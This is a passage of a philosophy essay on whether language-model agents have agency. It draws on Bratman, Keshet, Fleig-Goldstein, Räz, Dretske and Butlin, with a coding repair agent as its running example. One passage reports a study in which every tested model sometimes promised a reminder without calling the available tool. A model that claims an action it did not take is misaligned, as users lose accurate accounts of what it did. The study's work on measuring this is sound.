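Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, can object that self-production explains why something is alive but not why it acts. The plan, the failed test and the change of plan explain why the repair agent turned to the time-zone code, and it would have done the same if it had also maintained its own hardware. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models easily count as agents under computational functionalism, which treats thinking as drawing inferences from representations of the world.

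They answer that such an explanation leaves out what makes the behaviour purposeful for the system. The steps count as a successful repair because people want deliveries to arrive on the right day. A functionalist can reply that a goal belongs to a system if it organises what the system does, wherever the goal came from. The three conditions don't settle this central disagreement because they already require an agent's norms to come from its own organisation.

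Wheeler's *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?* (2011) makes a narrower objection to the philosopher Evan Thompson, who bases mind on autopoiesis, the process by which a living cell produces its own components and boundary. Wheeler imagines organisms whose building blocks maintain themselves as a unity but aren't autopoietic. They would still have something to preserve and better or worse ways of preserving it, so Wheeler concludes that self-maintenance explains the origin of purposeful behaviour and the material boundary adds nothing to the explanation. Even if this is right, it gives no reason to count the repair agent as an agent, because it doesn't maintain itself in any medium.

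In *Reply to Commentaries*, Thompson (2011) responds that the organisation of a cell's processes is what matters, rather than its physical boundary. Thompson is unsure whether a self-maintaining agent needs autopoietic parts. But such an agent would have to produce its own sensors and effectors and the mechanism that links them, and Thompson finds it hard to see how it could do this without something like a metabolism.

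Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, makes the opposite complaint that the three conditions are so loose that every AI system already meets them. Longin argues that these systems distinguish themselves from their environment, use computing resources to affect it, and pursue the goals their programmers gave them. But Barandiaran and colleagues reject energy use as the test of asymmetry, and they say that systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside are not models of agency. Longin's conclusion therefore depends on weaker conditions than theirs.

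### Machines that secure their own resources

In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a solar-powered robot that moves toward light when its charge is low. Magnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if it runs out of power. When a part fails, it orders a replacement, checks that the new part is compatible and installs it. It also repairs its outer shell. Schwitzgebel thinks engineers could build such a robot with familiar methods, and that it would be minimally autopoietic. His argument is about consciousness, but it applies equally well to agency.

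A defender might object that the robot doesn't make its own parts. Schwitzgebel answers that people can't make certain vitamins and amino acids either, and sometimes have them delivered. Thompson's stricter requirement is that the robot produce its sensors and effectors through its own self-maintaining activity, and in 2011 Thompson said that no existing robot met the three conditions. But Barandiaran and colleagues can accept the robot as an agent that isn't alive if its parts depend on one another and its behaviour maintains them.

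Suppose the coding agent had to pay for its own computing and would shut down for good if it repaired too few programs. It could make the same forty tool calls as before, for the same apparent reasons, but the outcome would now affect its survival. If that were enough to make it an agent, its agency would depend, awkwardly, on a billing arrangement that need not affect how it did the repair. Defenders of the self-maintenance view can accept this, since they hold that an agent must benefit or suffer from what it does. They can also deny that paying bills is enough, because the agent's work would still neither make nor renew its weights.

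### Whether a bacterium acts at all

According to Donald Davidson's theory, as Longin presents it, a system acts only when it does something intentionally and for a reason, and when suitable beliefs and desires bring that behaviour about. A bacterium has no intentions, reasons, beliefs or desires, so on this view it behaves but does not act. Wheeler similarly objects that treating the simplest living things as having minds hides the problem of how minds began and comes close to panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere.

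Thompson partly concedes this point, and would now say that all living things make sense of their surroundings and that cognition is one kind of sense-making. Barandiaran and colleagues define only minimal agency, and leave intentions and plans to theories of more complex agents. This makes it easier to accept that a bacterium acts, but also weakens the case against the repair agent. If minimal agency doesn't require planning or reasons, then the repair agent's failure to qualify might show only that it lacks what simple organisms have.

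One difficulty for the theory is whether a useful reflex counts as agency if it works independently of the rest of the organism. Barandiaran and colleagues want the whole agent to regulate its behaviour, but they leave this question open. In their example, a bacterium's swimming depends on its metabolism. A bacterium that steered by a fixed mechanism, regardless of its metabolism, might not qualify as an agent even if it reached the same sugar.

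Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deny agency to single-celled organisms as well as to language models. They hold that an individual must have learned something from its past, whereas Barandiaran and Almendros require only that a bacterium's past has kept it going.

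## Responding to a context and acting on a commitment

Premise (1) depends on a contrast between systems whose own past shapes what they do and systems that only respond to their present input. Two formulas make the contrast exact. In a pure response,

$$a=f(x)$$

where $a$ is what the system does, $x$ is its present input and $f$ is a fixed rule. In history-dependent behaviour,

$$a=f(x,h)$$

where $h$ stands for the system's own past choices and their results. A thermostat gives pure responses. A programmer who found last week that the date function was fine, and so looks elsewhere today, acts partly on $h$.

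The repair agent fits both formulas. Its weights don't change, so each forward pass depends only on the context. But at the nineteenth tool call that context is

$$x_{19}=(u,\,a_1,\,o_1,\,\ldots,\,a_{18},\,o_{18})$$

where $u$ is the user's request, $a_i$ is what the agent wrote and did at step $i$, and $o_i$ is the result. Everything after $u$ records the agent's past in this session. If someone deleted the failed rewrite from the record, and left the files and the failing test as they were, the agent would probably suspect the date function again.

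Whether a model is better described as responding to a context or acting on a commitment depends on whether the context counts as input or as part of the system. The same choice decides whether a system adapts within a session. One difference from people is that the model's record is text, which anyone can edit. If a user pasted in eighteen tool calls made by another model, formatted as the agent's own, the network would compute the same scores as if the agent had made them.

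### Three grades of commitment

A past choice can bear on later behaviour in three ways, each more demanding than the one before:

1. Availability: the choice is in the text, and the model can use it like any other fact.
2. Constraint: the choice guides later steps, and the system doesn't reopen it without a new reason.
3. Ownership: the system takes the choice as its own and answers for it, by defending it or by admitting a mistake and putting it right.

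Suppose that at its eighth call the repair agent notices another function that looks slightly more suspicious than the date function. If its plan is merely available, it may switch to the other function at once and switch back at the ninth call. A plan that constrains the agent would make it finish testing the date function first, because a slightly stronger suspicion is a poor reason to drop half-finished work. Being committed to a plan is also different from being stuck on it, as an agent would be if it kept rewriting the date function after the tests had shown it to be correct.

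In the repair, the plan was certainly available to the agent, since it was in the context. Experiments on whether models stick to their choices can test for constraint. Ownership is harder to establish. The agent wrote that its diagnosis was wrong, which looks like answering for a choice, but it would have written the same about another model's diagnosis if a user had presented that diagnosis as the agent's own.

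### Acting for a reason

On philosophy's standard account, which comes from Anscombe and Davidson, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. This account doesn't start from commitments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains that if you turn on a light and unintentionally alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something you do, because the same event is intentional under the description "turning on the light".

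On this account, acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. Davidson at first took a reason to consist of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Anscombe approached intention through the question "Why are you doing that?" If someone asks a programmer why they are restoring an old function, "I'm fixing the scheduler" and "I'm going to fix the scheduler" are both good answers, and Anscombe saw no sharp line between them.

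None of this requires a long history. People can wave an arm intentionally without planning it in advance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) points out. The standard account therefore gives premise (1) little support. It does require beliefs and desires, and most of its defenders think a system has these only if it has internal states with the right content. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, doubts that anyone will soon identify such states in a language model. Probes that seem to detect beliefs in a model's internal activity can fail when a sentence is negated.

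But the repair agent could fail the standard account and still be an agent. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that starting from human intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. Defenders of the standard theory can agree, and treat their theory as covering one important kind of agency among several.

### Bratman's planning theory

Davidson's early account had trouble explaining plans. Someone can intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is no action yet for a desire and a belief to explain. The philosopher Michael Bratman therefore treats intentions as states of mind in their own right that mainly serve to organise action over time.

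Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives two reasons for deciding things in advance. Deliberation takes time and effort, which people may not have when they need to act, and they also have to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. The main example is an intention to fly home on Sunday evening. The repair agent's decision to rewrite the date function seems to play the same four roles:

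| Role of the intention | Flying home on Sunday | Rewriting the date function |
|---|---|---|
| Settles a question | no more weighing of whether to go | no more comparing of suspects |
| Raises a problem of means | how to get to the airport | which lines to change and how to test them |
| Excludes incompatible options | no afternoon limousine, because of a plan to meet a friend | no unrelated edits that would confuse the test |
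| Resists reopening | stands unless something relevant changes | stands until the tests fail |

Bratman calls resistance to reconsideration a defining feature of intention. It can make sense to stick with a plan that one would drop on reflection, because reflection takes time and effort. Suppose you have decided to go to the theatre and find that the tickets are more expensive than you expected. If thinking again would lead to a slightly better evening but take more time and effort than the improvement is worth, it is reasonable to go in. But you must drop a plan if you learn that you can't carry it out, since nobody can rationally intend to do what they believe they can't do. At the eighteenth call, the repair agent had evidence that no change to the date function would make the tests pass, so Bratman's theory required it to drop the plan.

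Limits on time and effort also affect machines. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) observe that an ideal agent could work out the best action at every instant, but a real one takes time to calculate, and the world may change in the meantime. Working out whether to abandon a plan can take a language model thousands of tokens, even though it can draw on the whole context at each one, so a coding agent has a reason not to keep reconsidering its plan.

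*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) reads Bratman as saying that people form an intention, stop deliberating about ends and only then plan the means, and it objects that this order is wrong. Reinforcement learning, in which agents choose, observe the outcomes and compare them with what they expected, counts against this sequence. The repair agent also moved back and forth between deciding and planning. This is a problem for a strict sequence but less of one for the four roles, because Bratman allows people to reconsider a plan in light of later evidence.

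### How short a commitment can be

Intentions can cover very short periods. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, includes the intention to start one's car now, and notes that even this reaches slightly into the future. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, gives the example of a plan for answering questions at an interview the same evening. Neither example requires a plan to outlast a session of forty tool calls.

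The 2017 essay also describes a student who still plans to earn a law degree but switches from criminal law to tort law. The student keeps the larger plan and changes a smaller one, much as the repair agent kept the goal of passing the tests but gave up its first diagnosis. Bratman contrasts this student with Sartre's young man, who decides to stay with his mother and later decides to join the Free French instead. The young man may govern himself at each moment, since each decision expresses something he values, but he governs himself less well over time. A coding agent that alternated between two equally good fixes would have the same fault, and this could happen within a single session.

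A step can also be intentional without appearing in a plan. In "Two Faces of Intention", Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets. A player who hits one does so intentionally. But a rational player wouldn't have intended to hit both, and had no more intention to hit one than the other, so didn't intend to hit either. By the same reasoning, a coding agent might intentionally fix a bug with one of two rival patches without having planned for that patch to succeed.

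Bratman doesn't treat planning as necessary for agency, writing in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that "not all goal-directed agents are planning agents". A system could therefore fail to meet the planning theory's conditions and still act. Whether the repair agent meets them depends on whether its plan really played this role, and on whether something without human-like beliefs can have intentions.

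Bratman's ideas influenced a family of AI systems built around beliefs, desires and intentions. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, draws on that work but warns that a language model can reason fluently without keeping durable commitments. Ferreira is mainly interested in assistants that have standing commitments and decide for themselves when a situation calls for action. A coding agent that waits for a request lacks this ability, but Ferreira allows that such a system can still be an agent. Standing commitments give a system more agency, and they require something that persists from one task to the next.

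### Keshet's argument

Keshet asks for more than stable plans. The argument, with the premises labelled K1 to K4, runs:

- K1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency.
- K2. Commitment-bearing agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
- K3. Such agency is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
- K4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
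- So language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

K2 and K4 imply that models lack the kind of agency that involves bearing commitments. Concluding that models lack agency altogether also requires the premise that every agent bears commitments, which Keshet's examples don't show. Keshet contrasts a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. A cat that pushes a glass off a table fits neither description, because it does something but can't answer for it.

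Fleig-Goldstein also ties responsibility to commitments, so K2 is more contentious than K1. Intentionality here means being about something, and it is intrinsic if it doesn't depend on anyone else's interpretation. When you think there is a dog in the yard, the thought is about the dog for you. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only for the people who use it, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. The repair agent's false diagnosis is harder to classify, but it is more like a mistake, because no part of the system was broken and the agent gave up the diagnosis when the evidence went against it.

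The other half of K2, self-attributed action, means taking one's actions as one's own and recognising whether they live up to one's commitments. The philosopher David Velleman makes a related demand. He argues that explaining an action by desires and beliefs alone leaves out the agent's part in it, because people can disown the desires that move them, as a smoker might disown a craving. Alfred Mele replies that the smoker still takes part, though in a defective way, and that a theory of action needn't explain the finest kinds of action. Mele's reply limits what K2 can show, because a system without self-attribution might still act, even if it lacks the self-government we expect of responsible adults.

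Keshet's case for K4 relies partly on how models learn. Training teaches them to predict the next token of human text from the correct text before it, and Keshet says that sampling plays no part until the model is in use. This describes the first stage of training, but in later stages developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training favours those that score well. Fleig-Goldstein also mentions methods that train models to criticise and revise their own outputs. These later stages weaken the claim that a model never learned from its own attempts, though they don't prove that its words mean anything to it.

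Keshet also argues that a system trained only on text uses symbols that refer only to one another, and that adding images or sound has so far helped only a little. A coding agent's commands run programs, whose results depend on more than the model's predictions. But the agent receives those results as text too, and it has no bodily contact with the deliveries it is scheduling.

### Objections to Keshet

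One of the four objections Keshet considers draws on Dennett's intentional stance. Keshet replies that useful predictions don't make a system's states meaningful to the system. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers responsibility from prediction, but Keshet assumes that intrinsic meaning is something more than the patterns Dennett describes.

Another objection comes from functionalism. Keshet replies that matching inputs and outputs isn't enough for meaning or ownership, but this doesn't answer the objection, because functionalists can agree. They identify mental states by their causal roles inside a system, and two systems with the same outputs may differ inside. To refute functionalists, Keshet would have to show that models lack the relevant internal roles, or that even the right roles wouldn't be enough.

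Compatibilists think an action can be free even if earlier events fully caused it, as long as the agent was responsive to reasons. Keshet accepts this but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a model's behaviour. Both explanations can be true, because a statistical mechanism might be what makes a system responsive to reasons, as networks of neurons do in people. Keshet adds that even reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, don't recognise reasons as reasons. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* distinguishes actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable from actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable, and counts both as purposive. Even if Keshet is right that models don't recognise reasons as reasons, the repair could still be an action of the first kind.

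The last objection is that models produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet answers that a model may say in one context that people ought to keep their promises, defend breaking them in another, and have no way to reconcile the two. This is good evidence against a stable moral stance across sessions. Within one session, though, both statements would be in the context, and a user could ask the model to reconcile them. If it did so and kept to the result, that would be evidence of constraint, but weaker evidence of ownership, which Keshet ties to a point of view from which the model endorses what it wrote.

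### Sampling and choice

K3 matters most for Keshet's account of sampling. Keshet holds that freedom consists in authorship and doesn't require unpredictability, so a random draw can neither supply a choice nor rule one out.

People who toss a coin to pick between two equally good restaurants have made a decision once they stop comparing, book a table and turn down other invitations. Bratman likewise notes that planners sometimes settle on one of several equally attractive options. Suppose the repair agent had been equally likely to name either of two functions as the first suspect, and the decoder's random draw had picked the date function. That draw would be no more a choice than the way a coin lands. But the sampled words then entered the context, and the agent made more than a dozen calls acting on them. If the agent chose anything, its choice consisted in how those words guided its later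 actions.

### Measuring commitment

Keshet offers no test that could show that a model is committed. Fleig-Goldstein proposes one that doesn't require looking for beliefs inside the system. An experimenter picks a goal and changes the constraints on the system, for instance by limiting its memory or putting misleading text in its context. The system passes if it still pursues the goal as well as any system could under those constraints, which often means changing its strategy. Fleig-Goldstein calls this ability a meta-reflective capacity and argues that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has this capacity toward that goal.

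Commitment then comes in degrees. If $B(S)$ is the set of constraints under which system $S$ fails the test, then

$$S_1 \text{ is more committed than } S_2 \quad\text{if}\quad B(S_1)\subsetneq B(S_2)$$

A vegan who would eat meat only when starving is more committed than one who would eat it when starving and also to avoid an awkward dinner. The method can't rank a vegan who would eat meat only when starving against one who would eat it only to avoid an awkward dinner, because neither vegan's set of exceptions contains the other's.

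Fleig-Goldstein applies this distinction to two older models, GPT-3 and GPT-4. When a user told GPT-3 that 3 + 3 is 7, it might apologise and agree, whereas GPT-4 kept to 6. Fleig-Goldstein takes GPT-4's response as a sign of a real but limited commitment to norms of reasoning. By contrast, some image generators, when asked for a room with no elephant, drew an elephant, apologised when someone pointed it out, and drew another.

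The arithmetic case shows commitment to a norm rather than to an earlier choice. GPT-4 might have defended 6 just as firmly if somebody else had given that answer, and it could do so in the first exchange of a session. Bratman's kind of commitment would show up where the earlier choice made a difference, such as when two fixes are equally good and the agent sticks with the one it started. Fleig-Goldstein argues that the same capacity supports Bratman's plans, because a planner has to adapt to obstacles and take up new opportunities. That seems right about planning, but a test in which the experimenter chooses the goal can't show by itself that a past decision is guiding the system.

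The proposal also attributes commitment to very simple systems. A toaster that fetched bread when it ran out, and ordered more when the bread box was empty, would be committed to making toast. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this and says that such a weak commitment doesn't make the toaster responsible. Apologies pose a different problem. We expect committed people to own up to their failures, but models often respond to a serious error by praising the user's observation. Fleig-Goldstein answers that actions show commitment better than apologies do, and that a sincere apology depends on recognising an error as an error. This is a good reason to test what models do, but it leaves open whether a model owns its errors by correcting them, or whether ownership requires something else, such as having learned from one's own past.

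### Commitments outside the text

Some choices bind whatever comes later, even if nothing in the system remembers them. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, distinguish an agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the changes it has made to the world. They sort actions into four classes:

| Class | What undoing it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | nothing, because the world hasn't changed | reading a file |
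| Reversible | an exact inverse | creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable | a remedy that leaves a trace or a cost | sending an email, then a correction |
| Irreversible | no acceptable remedy exists | deleting the only copy of some data |

The repair agent reversed its rewrite of the date function. Suppose it had also emailed customers that their parcels would arrive a day late. Removing the email from the context would make the agent continue as if it had never sent one, but the customers would still have it.

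Zhai and colleagues conclude that reversibility limits how far an agent can adapt when a user changes a request midway. No planner can fully satisfy a new instruction that conflicts with something irreversible. When some steps can still be undone, their method returns to the point just before the earliest conflicting action that has no exact inverse. In 1,008 simulated runs with DeepSeek-V3, the method matched the quality of starting from scratch and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

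Effects in the world can carry out a system's commitment even when the system has no record of it. An effect that can't be undone isn't necessarily a commitment, though, since a flood also does permanent damage. Tang and colleagues note that agent theorists first understood commitment as sticking to one's own intentions, and later also as something one party owes another. In their test, a promise of a reminder counts as anchored only if the model calls a suitable tool in the same turn. Every model they tested sometimes made the promise without calling the tool, even though it was available. When the model does call it, the scheduler can send the reminder the next morning, even if the session has closed and no later session has any record of the promise.

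## The case that agency requires a history of one's own

Philosophers who argue that agency requires a history mostly start from control. If designers determined everything a system does, its behaviour seems to be up to them. Learning is one way for control to pass from the designers to the system. Commitments don't explain why an agent would need a past longer than a single session, because they can guide a system within one.

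### Control through learning

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, gives the most direct argument of this kind:

1. A system is an agent only if it controls what it does.
2. It controls what it does only if it owns the mechanism that produces its behaviour.
3. It can come to own that mechanism only by learning.
4. So a system that has never learned is not an agent.

Räz assumes that agency requires control but sets few other conditions. An agent needn't have intentions or be conscious. On this view, people become agents after birth, as they find out how the world responds to what they do.

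To defend the third premise, Räz uses a simple learning program called the projective simulation model. In its full form, the program can replay and recombine remembered episodes before it responds. The basic form just links each input to each possible move. It plays the invasion game, in which an attacker tries to get through a row of doors. Before each move the attacker shows an arrow, and the defending program has to move the same way to block it. Nobody tells the program what the arrows mean. It makes move $a$ in response to arrow $s$ with probability

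$$p_n(a\mid s)=\frac{h_n(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}h_n(s,a')}$$

where $h_n(s,a)$ is the strength of the link between them in round $n$. Every link starts with a strength of 1. After each round,

$$h_{n+1}(s,a)=h_n(s,a)-\phi\,\bigl(h_n(s,a)-1\bigr)+\lambda_n(s,a)$$

where $\phi$ sets how fast the program forgets. The reward $\lambda_n(s,a)$ is 1 if the program has just made that move in response to that arrow and blocked the attacker, and 0 otherwise. Without forgetting, one success raises the probability of the right response to an arrow from 1/2 to 2/3, and nine successes raise it to 10/11.

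Räz doesn't count the program's first move as an action, because it came from probabilities the designers set and a random generator. Räz treats the later probabilities, which are neither random nor chosen by the designers, as the program's own very simple reasons. A program with hard-wired correct responses blocks every attack from the start, but it isn't an agent, because its mechanism belongs to its designers.

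What is "neither designed nor random" isn't necessarily "up to the program". Nobody designed the course of a river, and it isn't random, but it isn't up to the river either. Unlike the river, the program has a standard of success, since only moves that block the attacker get stronger, but the designers chose that standard. Sripada argues in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* that this matters for blame. A system whose rewards favour cheese over grapes can't knowingly and competently choose grapes, and it can't learn to change the rewards, because they define what counts as learning. Sripada concludes that systems built this way are never truly responsible for what they do, and that people aren't either if human minds work the same way. So if Räz required an agent to choose its own standard of success, people might fail the test too. The way a rudimentary agent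 pursues a goal could still be its own even if it didn't choose the goal.

The idea of owning a mechanism appeared earlier in work on moral responsibility. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whom Räz cites, argued in 1998 that people are responsible for what they do only if it comes from a mechanism of their own, which depends on how they acquired it. They also noted how much learning matters as children become responsible. Their argument supports a historical condition on responsibility. It extends to agency only if acting requires the same ownership, which is doubtful because a cat can act without deserving blame.

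### Why depending on the past is not enough

In another version of the game, the arrows reverse their meaning after 250 rounds. One version of the learning program had been blocking over 90% of attacks. Its block rate drops below 10% after the reversal and then recovers, while the hard-wired program's rate drops to zero and stays there.

But a designer can easily write a program that copes with the reversal by picking a move for each arrow, repeating the move while it works and switching when it fails. This program's behaviour depends on its past, yet Räz denies that it is even a rudimentary agent, because its designers decided in advance how it would respond to every possible history. On this view, real learning requires that the mechanism itself can change through interaction with the world.

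It is hard to say exactly what this rules out. The learning program also applies a fixed rule to its past, since anyone with the record of arrows, moves and rewards can calculate its current probabilities from the two equations. Räz admits that the designers chose the learning rule and the structure of the network, so the difference must be how much the designers worked out beforehand.

Räz's maze example fits this reading. The program isn't given the route. It starts each attempt at the same place in a maze with 46 open squares and gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. Its early attempts take several hundred steps and its later ones about 15, one more than the shortest route. A designer could in principle store the best route through every possible maze, but the number of mazes grows exponentially with their size, so this soon becomes impossible in practice.

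A language model is closer to the program in the maze than to the one that switches moves, because nobody wrote down its response to every possible context. This does not settle whether the model acquired its responses in a way that makes them its own.

### Learning and reasons

Fred Dretske's argument is about reasons rather than control. As Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains it, Dretske held that action is behaviour governed by thought. The argument runs roughly as follows:

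1. Behaviour is action only if an internal state causes it because of what that state indicates about the world.
2. What a state indicates explains the behaviour only if it helps explain why the state came to cause that behaviour.
3. Only learning connects states to behaviour in this way.
4. So only a system that has learned can act.

A bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Because a certain state of its visual system occurs when a red pellet is in view, that state comes to trigger pecking. Dretske would say the bird now pecks because it thinks a red pellet is in front of it. A thermostat has a state that reliably indicates cold, but the manufacturer connected that state to the heating.

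Dennett objected that evolution or design could establish such a connection just as well as learning. One reply is that plants and thermostats would then count as agents. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying and suggests that agents need some independence from what their designers knew, but then grants Dretske the point without fully defending it. The third premise therefore needs the most support.

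In 1993 Dretske wrote that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning, but trained neural networks are both. Butlin points out that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets Dretske's conditions for agency. Training made certain internal patterns cause the label "panda" because those patterns occurred with pictures of pandas. By the same reasoning, a trained language model also meets the conditions. Butlin concludes that they are too weak, since AlexNet doesn't pursue any goal.

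### An accessible history

The requirement that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose is more specific, and it is the closest to premise (1):

1. A system is an agent only if what it does relates back to what it has experienced and learned as an individual.
2. This requires an accessible history, made up of what the individual has learned and achieved so far, to which its actions keep adding.
3. Current language models don't have an accessible history of this kind.
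4. So they are not yet agents.

An agent's environment and its repertoire, meaning the ways it can interact with that environment, also affect what it can do. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil expect agents to develop new goals as well. A capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone may then try to crack open other things.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply this account to Coscientist, a system that uses GPT-4 to search the web, run code and control laboratory equipment. When given a chemical reaction to perform, it works out the quantities and carries out the experiment. Its memory then resets, and they judge it more like a tool than an agent.

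Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil are more willing to attribute agency to the generative agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023, 25 characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character starts with a paragraph about its personality and relationships. Software records what the character does and sees, and retrieves relevant memories before its next move. A few times per simulated day, the software has the character draw general conclusions from its recent memories, for example that it likes music. The researchers prompted one character to hold a Valentine's party. It invited nine others, three of them invited more people, and the characters who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a case for calling these characters genuine agents within the simulation. Park and colleagues disagree, and compare them to animated Disney characters.

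I don't think these two cases show that a history has to outlast a session.

A character's whole record lies within one run of the simulation, just as Coscientist's lies within one experiment. Coscientist's later steps also depend on its earlier results, and the definition of an accessible history gives no reason to exclude them. The characters, however, form new plans and reflect on what they have done, while Coscientist uses four fixed tools to pursue the goal it was given. Those differences might explain the two judgments better than the length of the history does.

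### Three histories

A language model's history could mean any of three things:

| History | What it leaves behind | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | the weights | every session that runs the same model |
| The present session | the context so far | this session only |
| Earlier sessions | nothing, unless someone stores notes or trains the model on the records | any session that reads the notes or uses the retrained model |

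Premise (1) requires a history that builds up across sessions, most obviously a history of earlier sessions. But Räz and Dretske are concerned with how a system acquired its mechanism, and the system needn't remember acquiring it. Dretske's bird could forget every pellet it ever ate and still peck because of what it learned from them. For a language model, training might count as this kind of history.

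### What the training has to be like

Butlin argues that only some kinds of training produce agents. In supervised learning, which produced AlexNet, the system gets the correct output for each input, and its outputs don't affect its next input. In reinforcement learning, it gets rewards instead of correct answers, and each output affects the next input. To do well, it has to learn which outputs lead to rewards later.

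One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

$$R+\beta\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $\beta$ sets how much later rewards count, and $Q(s',a')$ is what the system currently expects to earn from its best option in the state it has just reached. Suppose that running a test earns nothing by itself but leads to a state where the best action is worth 10. If $\beta$ is 0.9 and the system valued running the test at 0, the result is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate goes up. The system comes to run the test because of what it leads to.

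Butlin argues that the mark of agency is sensitivity to instrumental value: an agent produces outputs because it has learned, in a way that is sensitive to their later effects, that they help it do well over a stretch of interaction. On this view, a program that plans perfectly using a model of the world supplied by its programmers isn't an agent, because it hasn't learned. A system trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner's every move isn't an agent either. Swampman, an exact copy of an adult that appears by chance, also isn't an agent at first.

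One objection is that reasoning in the moment is enough for action. Butlin replies that this would make it hard to distinguish AlexNet from a system that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. This reply shows that a system can act without such reasoning, but not that a system that does reason, as the repair agent seems to, also needs a history of learning.

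In 2022 Butlin held that a language model trained only to predict text isn't an agent, because its predictions during training never affected its next input. In a later paper, *The agency in language agents* (summarised in the teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*), Butlin counts chatbots fine-tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback as agents, with the reservation that their training rewarded responses to single prompts rather than whole conversations. Such a chatbot could learn to choose words that lead to a good answer, but not to ask a question whose benefit comes three turns later.

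Training on multi-step tasks removes that reservation. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes models that learn from data their own interactions generate, including models for robots whose weights change in response to sequences of actions and feedback. Developers can train a coding model in a similar way: the model attempts a repair over many tool calls, tests score the result, and training strengthens the choices that led to success. Reading a failing test then becomes worthwhile because it helps the model make the repair later.

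If the repair agent's model had this kind of training, it meets Butlin's conditions even though its weights no longer change. Butlin holds that a frozen system still acts, because its past learning still explains what it does. Räz says the mechanism must be able to change, which may be a stricter condition. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin adds that reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons.

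Training of this kind also weakens the contrast that premise (1) relies on. The model's own past attempts, and how they turned out, shaped its weights over many separate runs. This is close to a cumulative history, except that it stops growing when training ends.

### Whether training belongs to the session's individual

The obvious objection is that the session that repaired the scheduler made none of those attempts itself. Training shaped the weights, and every session that uses them starts out the same, much as members of a species are born with the same instincts. On this view, training is the history of a kind of system, and the individual in the session had no part in it.

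Whether this is right depends on what the individual is. A paper listed on Butlin's PhilPeople page considers which entity associated with a language model, if any, has a mind. Its strongest candidates are roughly a single running instance, a persona within an instance, and a persona that belongs to the model more generally. The same question arises for agency. Training was part of the agent's own past if the agent is something that many sessions share, but not if it is a single instance, whose past began with the prompt.

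Even then, the comparison with instinct isn't quite right. Butlin notes that natural selection changes populations, while learning changes a single system through feedback on its outputs. Training is more like learning, because it changes one set of weights in response to the outputs they produce, and copies are made only afterwards. Suppose someone trained one of Räz's defenders until it blocked nearly every attack, then ran copies on two machines. The designers still wouldn't have chosen the probabilities, so copying the program wouldn't give them back control. It would be strange to say that the original was an agent but neither copy is.

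The objection is stronger as a defence of van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's requirement. They require a past that distinguishes an individual from others of its type, and training can't provide one if every session shares the same training.

### Learning from the context

A system might also learn during the session. In-context learning changes how a model performs a task through what is in its context, without changing its weights. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil give the example of a model that doesn't know how to multiply until its instructions explain multiplication as repeated addition. That model learns from instruction, but in-context reinforcement learning is closer to the invasion game because the model tries something, reads how well it worked and does better the next time.

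A user could play the invasion game with a language model, using two made-up symbols so that it can't rely on what it learned about arrows in training. At first the model has to guess, and after each round the user tells it whether it blocked the attack. If it settles on the right responses, and then changes them when the user swaps the symbols' meanings, it has done what Räz's program did. The text of the earlier rounds shapes the model's responses, as the link strengths shape the program's. The model's weights stay the same throughout, but so do the program's two equations, so the objection that the mechanism hasn't changed would count against both.

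The model might also meet Dretske's conditions. Its internal response to a symbol would come to cause a move to the left because that symbol had accompanied attacks on the left. The connection would disappear with the context, but the conditions don't require it to last for any particular length of time.

It is less clear that the repair agent learned in this sense. One failed test ruled out its diagnosis, but the agent could have inferred this from the evidence without acquiring any new disposition. Räz also observes that a learner has to learn quickly enough to act on what it learns before its environment changes. Forty tool calls leave little room for trial and error.

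A model that generalises well needs fewer trials. In another of Räz's games, each arrow has a colour that never appears again. A program that treats every coloured arrow as new never does better than chance, but one that can group arrows by direction learns the game. Language models face a similar problem because their context changes at every step, so what they learn from it has to carry over to text they haven't seen.

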